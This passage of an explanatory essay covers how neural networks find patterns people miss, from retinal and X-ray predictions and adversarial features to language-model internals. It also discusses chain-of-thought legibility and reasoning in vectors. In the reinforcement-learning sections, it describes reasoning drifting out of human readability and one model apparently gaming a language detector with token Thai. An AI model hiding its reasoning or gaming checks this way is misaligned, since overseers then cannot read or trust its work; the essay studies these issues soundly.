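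Both sets of test photographs came from the same sources as the training photographs. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had replicated the result. In 2021, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reported a replication in which a network trained on 84,743 photographs reached an AUC of 0.93. On 252 photographs from a different clinic, the network was right 78.6% of the time, and it did worse when disease had damaged the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. So networks can predict sex from retinal photographs, though less well on unfamiliar photographs than the 0.97 suggests.

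Poplin and colleagues looked for the evidence by training smaller networks that produce heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the answer. For sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But nobody can tell from a heat map whether the disc's size, color or edge matters. The smaller networks were also less accurate than the ones that scored 0.97, and they may have relied on different evidence.

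### Race in X-rays that no longer look like X-rays

Radiologists generally believe that they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in total. The AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from a different one. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96 per patient) and, less well, from mammograms (0.81).

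The team then tested the obvious explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Predict race from all of them | 0.65 at most |
| Bone density | Dim the brightest parts of the X-ray and retrain | 0.94 or more |

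Differences between hospitals or machines didn't explain the result either, since networks still did well when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment.

The researchers then applied a high-pass filter, which removes gradual changes in brightness and leaves only fine texture. The radiologists on the team saw no anatomy in the filtered images and couldn't tell that they were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. Networks also did better than chance on X-rays shrunk to four pixels by four. *Reading Race*, the preprint by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), describes a test that divided each X-ray into nine squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91, and a network that saw only one of the top six squares still reached 0.81 to 0.88. The researchers could not isolate any feature responsible for the result.

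Some evidence points toward an ordinary explanation. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on patients chosen so that each group had the same mix of diseases, the AUC fell to 0.75. Some of that drop may have come from a smaller training set, but the networks may also have detected signs of disease that the diagnoses didn't record. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks given ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex at other hospitals more accurately than race. They seemed to predict race indirectly, through other patient characteristics that differ between groups. In *Bias in vital signs* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

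If a network is picking up many traces of people's health and circumstances, there may be no single visual sign of race. This explanation seems plausible, particularly since race is partly a social category, but it doesn't explain how such traces survive in an image that no radiologist recognises as an X-ray.

### Adding up faint differences

A pattern can be strong as a whole even if every part of it is too weak to notice. As an invented example, suppose that 10,000 spots on the retina are each brighter in men on average, by one fortieth of the normal variation between people, and that the spots vary independently. Someone who compared a single spot in a man's photograph and a woman's would correctly pick the man's in 50.7% of pairs, barely better than chance.

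Suppose a computer adds up the brightness of all 10,000 spots. Measured in units of one spot's normal variation, the average difference between the men's and women's totals is 10,000 × 1/40 = 250. The random variation grows only with the square root of the number of spots, so the totals for each sex vary by √10,000 = 100. If the totals follow a bell curve, the computer picks the man in about 96% of pairs. People miss the difference because they don't see by adding up 10,000 brightness values, and no part of the picture looks different to them.

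Such a pattern is also fragile. If someone brightened every spot in a woman's photograph by a fortieth of the normal variation, her total would rise by 250 and the computer would usually classify her as a man, though the photograph would look the same to a person. Pictures altered in this way to fool a network are called adversarial examples, and researchers had often regarded them as evidence of defects in the network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them arise because networks use real patterns that people can't see.

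They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the class, which means that the average

E[y · f(x)]

is above zero. It is *robustly useful* if the average is still above zero after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

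In the retinal example, let f be the total brightness minus the midpoint between the two sexes' averages. Then E[y · f(x)] is 125. An opponent who may change each spot by a fortieth can lower this to −125, so the feature is useful but *non-robust*. A dog's ears in a photograph are more robust, because a change too small to see can't remove them.

Their main experiment used a standard set of small photographs sorted into ten classes:

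1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. They took a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and picked a class for it at random, such as "cat".
3. They altered the photograph very slightly so that the network classified it as a cat. To a person, it still looked like the same dog.
4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat", and did the same with the other training photographs.
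5. They trained a new network on only these pictures and labels.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

A person looking at the new training set would see dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs, and would learn nothing from it. But the new network classified ordinary photographs well. Only the slight alterations connected the training pictures to their labels, so the alterations to the pictures labelled as cats must have contained something also present in ordinary photographs of cats.

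Faint traces of whiskers or ears in the alterations are unlikely to explain this result. In another version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave all the pictures in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog, for example, was labeled a cat. A network that relied on visible features would then label ordinary dogs as cats, but a network trained on these pictures also did well on ordinary photographs.

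### Objections to the account

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use non-robust features, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular network. Some adversarial examples are therefore defects that the theory doesn't explain, but they don't undermine the experiment with the mislabelled photographs.

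Gabriel Goh objected that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust without containing a hidden pattern. For example, adding meaningless noise to a measure of how visible the ears are can produce a feature that is useful because of the ears and non-robust because of the noise. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but reply that if all non-robust features were of this kind, the new network would have failed on ordinary photographs.

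There is also some doubt about whether people are blind to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did better than chance on most of the images. People may therefore perceive some of what a network uses but have never had a reason to pay attention to it.

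The same paper calls for a theory of artifacts in deep learning, which points to the harder problem of telling where a pattern comes from. The ordinary photographs in the test came from the same collection as the training photographs, so a pattern that holds throughout the collection would pass the test whether it came from cats or from the way people photograph cats and store the files. The experiment therefore shows that the patterns are real features of the data, but not that they are all facts about animals.

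One remedy is to train networks to ignore any pattern that an invisible change to the picture could reverse. This brings a network's reasons closer to people's own. However, *Ignition Phase* (2025), which builds on Ilyas and colleagues' account, notes that such training commonly makes networks less accurate on ordinary pictures.

### Teaching people to see the difference

Another remedy is to teach people what the network has learned, as researchers did with grandmasters and AlphaZero's plans. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*. They trained a network on 3,306 photographs to tell a person's sex from the retina, then studied heat maps and pictures that a program had altered so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions had extra tubes that looked like blood vessels,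 and a more prominent optic disc. Impressions from such pictures can mislead, so the researchers used them only to write 14 specific hypotheses, which they tested on photographs that had not been used to train the network.

Nine hypotheses passed a test on 100 photographs, and five of those passed again on another 400. In men's eyes, the blood vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and they covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Without the second test, optic disc size would have been a convincing but wrong explanation of the network's success. Men seemed to have clearly larger optic discs in the first 100 photographs, but most of that difference disappeared in the next 400.

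The researchers then showed pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 novices with no experience of retinal images. Before training, the ophthalmologists picked the man's eye in 51.6% of pairs and the novices in 52.0%, so both groups were guessing. After about fifteen minutes of instruction and practice, they scored 65.9% and 66.2% respectively.

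The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a skill that professionals take years to acquire. After researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to novices, the novices did as well as the professionals. In both cases, finding out what to look for was harder than seeing it. The ophthalmologists' failure before the lesson is therefore weak evidence about the limits of human vision, because nobody had ever told them which eyes belonged to men and asked them to find a difference.

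But the lesson covered only part of what networks can find. AUC is the expected score on a test with pairs like these, so people's 66% is roughly comparable with the 97% of Poplin and colleagues' network, though the photographs were different. Delavari and colleagues' own network, which had little training data, reached an AUC of only 0.66 on one set of photographs and 0.73 on another. People learned to do about as well as this weak network, but that doesn't show whether they could learn what the stronger one uses.

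The features that passed both tests also differ only slightly between men and women. Men had an average of 349 branching points and women 333, but within each sex the number typically varied by more than 50. Shown one image from a man and one from a woman, a person who could count the branching points perfectly would pick the man's about 58% of the time from this feature alone.

Researchers using features that already have names have come closer to the networks' accuracy. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that a combination of measurements, including retinal color, optic disc shape and blood vessel positions, gave an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Delavari and colleagues object that the original study tested about forty measurements without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the differences could be due to chance. It is also unclear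 whether the networks use the same measurements.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) matched men and women with diabetes for age, ethnicity and severity of disease, then looked for sex differences in 2,967 photographs of their eyes (*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*). Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue more generally that people can learn from what networks have learned if they combine explanation tools with reasoning about causes (*Explainable AI*). But in March 2026 *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features used to predict sex as elusive, despite heat maps and measurements.

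### Whether a statistical description is enough

People can read every pixel value in a retinal photograph and check the network's answer against the patient's record. With enough time, they could follow every multiplication that led to the answer. But they mostly don't understand why the network classifies the photograph as a man's.

People may be unable to grasp some patterns in the way they grasp that a dog has ears. In the invented example, the full rule could be a list of 10,000 spots, each with a slightly different weight, which nobody could memorise or apply by eye. A person with a calculator could apply it, but would be in much the same position as the clerk who works through a program by hand.

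A statistical description of the pattern can be much shorter than the list. "Men's retinas are very slightly brighter in thousands of places, and the differences add up" is one sentence, and a person can use it to predict that covering a small part of the photograph should hardly matter and covering most of it should matter a lot. Making such predictions is part of grasping the pattern.

Such descriptions can also be wrong, which suggests that they have content. If the evidence of race in an X-ray consisted of independent faint differences spread evenly over the image, a network given only one of the nine squares should reach an AUC of about 0.7. But Banerjee and colleagues found 0.81 to 0.88 for six of the squares. Different parts of the X-ray must therefore repeat much of the same evidence. A description that included this would help people understand the pattern a little better, even if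 they still couldn't name anything in the picture.

This is still only a partial understanding, because it describes the pattern without explaining its cause. We can also name a pattern without knowing its cause. An ophthalmologist who has learned that men's retinal vessels branch more has a rule that often works, but she doesn't know why they do, much like Skemp's pupil with his formula for the area of a rectangle. Geneticists have the same difficulty with height, which is influenced by thousands of genetic variants that each have a tiny effect. They understand fairly well how this works in general, but can't give a short reason why a particular person is taller than her sister.

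A defender of the argument from comprehensible inputs could reply that people never fully understood the retinal photographs, since they saw the pixels but missed the pattern. But if understanding a photograph means knowing every pattern in it, people don't fully understand even a photograph of a cat, and the first premise would almost never be true. If it means being able to read the pixels and recognise the objects, people do understand retinal photographs, and the conclusion still doesn't follow.

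The more urgent problem for someone overseeing a medical network is that it might use a pattern nobody can see. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays and could predict from its internal activity which patients were Black, with an AUC of 0.86. This doesn't prove that the network used race in its diagnoses. But if it did, and misdiagnosed Black patients as a result, a radiologist could not tell by looking at the same X-rays.

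A hospital can still detect the problem by comparing the network's error rates for different groups of patients. Gichoya and colleagues recommend such audits, and advise that collections of medical images include patients' self-reported race where possible. If that information were removed for the sake of fairness, the network could still infer race from the images, but auditors could no longer check whether its errors differed by race.

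## Language models trained on human writing

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns from an enormous collection of books, articles, web pages and computer code. People wrote nearly all of it for other people, whereas nobody arranged the faint patterns in a retinal photograph for a reader, which may be why people miss some of them. No one could read the whole collection, but for almost any page, there is someone who can understand it. Outside games and mathematics, it is hard to find a system that better fits the first premise of the argument from comprehensible inputs.

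In this early training, a program shows the model the start of a text, and the model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. A person always wrote that token, but it does not follow that the best such a model can do is write like a person.

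### Predicting text and writing it

Yudkowsky rejects this conclusion in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), where "GPTs" means language models like OpenAI's. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. A person can easily write a line by choosing 83 and 97, multiplying them, and typing "8051, 83, 97". A model given only "8051" has to predict "83", and the only reliable way to do that is to factor the number. If the primes have several hundred digits each, a laptop can still multiply them almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time with existing computers. A perfect predictor of the list would therefore need far more ability than the person who wrote it.

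*Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a medical example. A patient becomes confused and starts to shake on the third day in hospital, and the next word of the report describes the level of ammonia in the patient's blood. Suppose the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the actual word is "normal". The usual penalty is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual word. The penalty here is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated". The training program then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gives "normal" a higher probability in cases like this one.

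The doctor copied that word from a laboratory result, but the model has to infer it from the symptoms, so training on many reports favours weights that capture something about ammonia and illness. As with the retinal photographs, a doctor could understand each of a million case reports and still miss a pattern that runs through all of them.

Critics of Yudkowsky's argument reply that the difficulty of a task doesn't determine what a model will learn from it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A model trained on this game would probably still win only a third of the time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to predict the factors of very large numbers either. A model has limited capacity, and training tends to use it where a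 given amount reduces errors the most.

A model's best reasoning might also depend on imitation. When asked how a news story will turn out, a model could predict the outcome directly or predict what a careful person would write while working it out. If the second method works better, much of the model's skill consists of reasoning steps it learned from people, which other people can probably follow.

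Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. His examples support a weaker claim, that learning to predict human text doesn't limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. If Anyone Builds It makes only this weaker claim and grants that nobody knows whether language models will automate science. Recent machine-made proofs also support the weaker claim, though later stages of training probably contributed to those proofs. Finding out whether the models think as people do requires examining how they work internally.

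### Human concepts or alien ones

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, according to which the structure of the world leads many different kinds of learner to the same concepts, including the ones people use. He reasons that most details of a thing make no difference at a distance. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone outside the container can predict nearly everything that matters to them from the air's temperature, pressure and volume. Any learner with limited memory does well to keep those three numbers and forget the rest. Wentworth thinks everyday concepts such as "tree" are summaries of the same sort.

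The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will learn concepts unlike human ones. There may be many ways to divide up the world, and people may have settled on theirs because of their particular needs and senses. Other concepts may be more useful for prediction, in which case training for accuracy will favour them. Reality may also be very unlike people's picture of it, in which case a model that describes it better will have less in common with them.

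According to the essay, these pressures are unlikely to affect all concepts equally. The concept "dog" is hard to improve on if the task is to say which animals are dogs. But physicists have replaced the ancient Greeks' concepts of matter and motion several times, and a superhuman AI would probably continue the process. It might also invent concepts that make sense only within its own projects, as "pawn" makes sense only within chess. Better concepts can require more computation. Calculating a cannonball's path from quantum mechanics, for example, takes far more work than using Newton's laws. The essay argues that this extra computation will matter less as AI systems become more capable.

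Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore hold for concepts such as dogs but not for those in physics. Comparing models of increasing ability is one way to test this. If the hypothesis holds, stronger models should keep using concepts that people recognise. The essay instead predicts, based on a chart by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, that models' concepts will become clearer to people as the models approach human ability and then stranger as they pass it.

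Language models are a poor test of why a machine shares human concepts, because they could have learned "tree" from the way people use the word. AlphaZero rediscovered human chess ideas without training on any human games, which is better evidence for Wentworth's view. But a language model could be evidence against his view if it has learned something that no text describes.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* discusses how Claude predicts where each line will end when it continues a text whose lines all have about the same width. Researchers at Anthropic found that it represents the relevant quantities as positions along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. No typist works like this, but the researchers worked out the method and described it with geometry that mathematicians already knew.

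### Finding words inside a model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the concepts that Claude models use without writing them down. A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, which every layer reads and changes. After the last layer, a fixed table W_U converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vectors in the middle layers have no such conversion, so the team built one by measuring how a small change to a middle vector affects the final vectors at the same position and later ones:

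J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], averaged over positions t, later positions t′ ≥ t, and a thousand texts.

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and J_ℓ is a table of average effects, known in mathematics as a Jacobian matrix. The averaging separates what a vector generally disposes the model to say from how the model happens to be using it in one text. The *Jacobian lens* then reads a vector with

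lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later on.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it answered 8. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. To test whether the model was using this concept, they replaced the "spider" part of the vectors with the corresponding part for "ant", and the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and then 49 at successively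 later layers.

These steps are very readable. Sometimes the lens even shows an ordinary word for an inference that most people couldn't make, such as identifying a protein's biological function from its amino acid sequence.

However, the readable part of the model's internal activity is small. About 25 of the lens's word vectors are active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in that activity. Yet this part has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers. The researchers split the model's representation of concepts, such as a sport, into a part the lens could express, which made up only 6–7% of the variation, and a remainder. When the model had picked a sport and the researchers swapped only the expressible part for another sport's, the new sport became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

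### What the lens cannot read

The model also uses the other 90% of its activity. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the lens's "Spanish" with "French". When asked to name a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Similarly, in the line-break task, the lens showed no character count while the model was only continuing the text, yet the lines ended in about the right place. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, the count appeared in the lens, and changing it there changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

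A model can hold the same information in one form that people can read as words and in another that they can't, and it may use only the second. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this hidden processing to the brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture. Much of it may be equally routine, since the features that another method identified outside the part the lens reads were mostly grammar and bookkeeping.

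But the lens can't rule out alien concepts there, because it can't show a concept that people have no word for. It has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it can show even "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) only as two separate words.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts fit together. A reader who sees only "dog", "man" and "bite" can't tell who bit whom. At some positions, the researchers couldn't make sense of the highest-ranked words, and they don't know whether these reflected noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something meaningful they had failed to recognise. An outside article, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an openly available model, so other people can at least look at such readouts themselves.

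### Why written reasoning can become unreadable

The easiest place to look for a model's reasoning is its chain of thought, the text it writes while working toward an answer. Writing this text seems to partly replace the readable words inside the model. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed those words, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on school math problems if it had to answer at once, but the suppression hurt its performance far less if it could write out the steps.

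A model that has learned only from human text writes readable steps because people did. Later training often uses a different method, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards good attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model. The program rewarded a correct final answer and the right format, with the reasoning between two markers, and nothing else. For each problem the model wrote a group of attempts, and the program compared each attempt with the others:

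advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two of four attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely. A correct attempt in clear English gets the same +1 as a correct attempt in a mixture of English, Chinese and private abbreviations.

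This removes the pressure to be readable but doesn't by itself push the model toward gibberish, because the model starts with human habits and something has to displace them. An abbreviation might save space, or one language might suit a problem better than another. A strange word might also appear in a few correct attempts by chance and then become more common. A commenter on *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that models pick up gibberish by accident and only later learn to use it. If this hypothesis is right, it would explain why some experiments might find gibberish useless and others find that removing it makes the answers worse.

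### Mixed languages and a faulty server

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, and attributes the mixing to the model's earlier training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese. Language mixing is a mild kind of illegibility, because a bilingual reader can follow it and a program can translate it. OpenAI's o3 developed a stranger vocabulary. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist gives the impression of one user, without measurements, that o3's reasoning on hard science questions begins in an odd but legible dialect and soon drifts into phrases like "vantage parted illusions".

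The post does have measurements for R1, the model that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero. Another pseudonymous researcher, Jozdien, had given R1 100 graduate-level science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o score each chain of thought for illegibility. Many of the chains dissolved into unrelated fragments of words. Jozdien had used a copy of R1 run by a hosting company called Targon. Nostalgebraist suspected a fault in the way Targon ran the model, and repeated the test with the same code on a copy run by another company, Novita:

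| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain from Novita scored above 5. Since Novita and Targon were supposed to be running the same model, most of the gibberish probably came from Targon's setup rather than DeepSeek's training. Jozdien found this convincing, and added that the grader may also have given high scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

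The gibberish doesn't seem to have helped. Of the 60 chains from Targon that scored 7 or more, 42 led to a wrong answer. Hard questions alone don't seem to explain both the gibberish and the mistakes. On the questions where Targon's chains were least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's answers to the same questions. Jozdien points out that illegible reasoning might still be better than no reasoning, even if it is worse than legible reasoning. Nostalgebraist doubts this but didn't test it.

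These results are weak evidence that reinforcement learning leads to useful reasoning that people can't read. R1-Zero's mixture of languages was useful, but people could read most of it with help. The word fragments from Targon were unreadable and apparently useless. O3's odd phrases might be an example of the more worrying case, text that is both useful and unreadable, but nostalgebraist's post includes no test of whether they contributed to its answers.

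### The price of readable reasoning

DeepSeek restored much of R1's readability by first training it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, then rewarding it during reinforcement learning for keeping to one language. The company reported that the language reward slightly reduced performance. R1 still sometimes mixes languages, according to a press summary from Nature Asia.

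*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a penalty for mixing languages in another model's training. Any response to an English prompt that contained a non-English token received the lowest score in its batch minus 10. If the lowest score was −2, for example, the mixed response got −12, however good its answer was.

Other schemes give less reward for readability. *Think Natively* (2025) tested one that gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for staying in the language of the question. If a model answers correctly with probability p in the user's language and q in English, its expected reward is 0.9p + 0.1 for staying in the user's language and 0.9q for switching. Switching earns more reward when q is more than about 11 percentage points above p. A model much better at reasoning in English than in Thai would learn to answer Thai questions in English.

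*Think Natively* also presents a training method, M-Thinker, and claims that it almost overcomes the trade-off between accuracy and using the language of the question. After two rounds of training, the models gave correct answers in that language more often than the original models gave correct answers in any language. This suggests that models can keep their reasoning readable without losing much accuracy, at least for small models on math problems.

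A later paper, *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), casts some doubt on this. M-Thinker's language reward relies on an off-the-shelf detector that only classifies the whole response as being in the required language or not. When the researchers added a reward from a stronger model that judged the reasoning, M-Thinker's reasoning that was supposed to be in Thai or another non-English language often contained a lot of English and Chinese. One sample repeats scraps of Thai among Chinese characters and broken algebra. The paper suggests that the model was relying on its stronger English and Chinese reasoning and adding just enough of the required language to pass the detector. If so, the Thai contributed least to the answer.

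A reward for readability improves only what its test can detect. Nemotron-Cascade's penalty would catch a single Chinese character but miss "vantage parted illusions", because all three words are English. A better test would require a reader to use the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* proposes judging a stronger model's reasoning by whether weaker models can use it. This is closer to following a derivation than to recognising its language, though reasoning that a weaker model can use might still confuse a person.

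### Reasoning without words

Even a perfect reward for readable text would not keep a model's reasoning readable if the model stopped writing it as text. When a model writes a chain of thought, it converts its final vector into a single token, which becomes the input for the next step. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits. A model could instead use the final vector directly as its next input. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained a version of GPT-2, a small and by then old model, to reason this way. One advantage is that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a token usually commits the model to one.

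The text was never a complete record of a model's reasoning, because an ordinary model can also use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens. But Gurnee and colleagues observe that a model has only a fixed number of layers between one token and the next. If a problem needs more sequential steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write some of them down. A model that reasons in vectors doesn't have to, so people lose the part of the record that was easiest to read.

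If a model reasoned in vectors, researchers might still be able to read them with something like the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the readable part of a model's activity takes the form of words because producing words is the only way the model can act. If that is right, a model that could pass along thousands of vectors before writing anything would be under less pressure to keep them close to words, and the lens might gradually stop working. Their explanation also predicts that models able to generate images will develop a visual counterpart to these internal words. Researchers could look for this without building a model that reasons in vectors.

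## Evolved circuits that used unplanned physical effects

In the cases so far, people could list what went into the system, such as the rules of a game or a collection of photographs. Two experiments at the University of Sussex show that such a list can be incomplete. In both, a computer program designed electronic circuits by trial and error, and some of the circuits depended on physical effects that nobody had planned for.

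### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson describes the earlier experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that can be rewired by loading new settings into its memory. The chip had a grid of 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of it. Eighteen bits set each cell's logical function (such as "and" or "or") and which signals it sent to its four neighbours, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit.

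The input was a square wave, a voltage that switches between high and low, at either 1,000 or 10,000 cycles a second (1 kHz or 10 kHz). The output had to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other, which many people thought was impossible. An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while even the faster wave takes a ten-thousandth of a second to complete a cycle.

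Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that imitates natural selection:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and gave the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
3. It scored the circuit on how much its output differed between the two tones.
4. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by copying and recombining strings, with a preference for high scorers. It also flipped two or three bits in each new string on average.
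5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 with the new set.

If iₜ is the output voltage added up over burst t, the score was proportional to

| k₁ Σ iₜ (over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ iₜ (over the 10 kHz bursts) |.

The constants k₁ and k₂ were nearly equal, and Thompson adjusted them so that a circuit that only copied its input would score zero. The formula did not measure how a circuit worked, so any physical effect that moved the output voltage in the right direction raised the score.

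The best circuit in the first generation put out a steady 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input, and by generation 2,800, the best one separated the tones, though its output still flickered. The last faults disappeared at around generation 4,100. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

As the circuits evolved, their outputs had shapes that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. Each logic gate on the chip is a small group of transistors, and engineers design circuits so that only a gate's two extreme voltages matter, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Thompson's procedure didn't require this, so the voltages in between could matter too.

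### The disconnected cells

Thompson tested which cells the final circuit needed by having a program fix cells' outputs at constant values and keep each change if the circuit still worked. The circuit used only 32 of the 100 cells. Fixing certain cells made it perform worse even though no wiring led from them to the output. Thompson suggested that these cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields.

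Popular accounts exaggerate this result. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, reports five such cells on top of the 32, and says the circuit stopped working without them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) counts 37 cells and says the circuit couldn't tell the tones apart if any one of the five was disabled. But Thompson reports that the circuit uses 32 cells, without an additional five. When he held one of the disconnected cells in the top-left corner at a constant value, the only effect was some stray pulses or a short delay. Doing the same to one in the bottom-right severely impaired the circuit, but two of the circuit's working connections also ran through that cell.

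The chip's temperature had stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C while the procedure ran, and the circuit worked perfectly in that range. Thompson then tested the chip at 43 °C and 23.5 °C. In the heat, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts, and in the cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone occasionally jumped to 5 volts. Because these errors were only occasional, Davidson's statement that the circuit "only works" over a ten-degree range is too strong.

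Thompson also loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution fully restored performance.

### What the later analysis explained

In 1997 Thompson told Davidson that he didn't have "the faintest idea" how the evolved circuit worked. By 1999 he and his colleague Paul Layzell could explain most of it.

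At 1 kHz a square wave stays high for half a millisecond at a time, and at 10 kHz for a twentieth of a millisecond. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit responded to the length of these high pulses. Their logic diagram of the circuit implied that a high input would stop nearly all activity within about 20 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The circuit then did nothing for the rest of the pulse. But within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output was correct for the pulse's length, so something must have been keeping track of time while the circuit was idle.

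They looked for hidden activity during the pulse. They measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit from working, but when it still worked, they saw no activity during the pulse. They built a detector from two cells to catch signals too brief to observe directly, and it detected none. Finally, they simulated the circuit on a computer and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could distinguish the tones.

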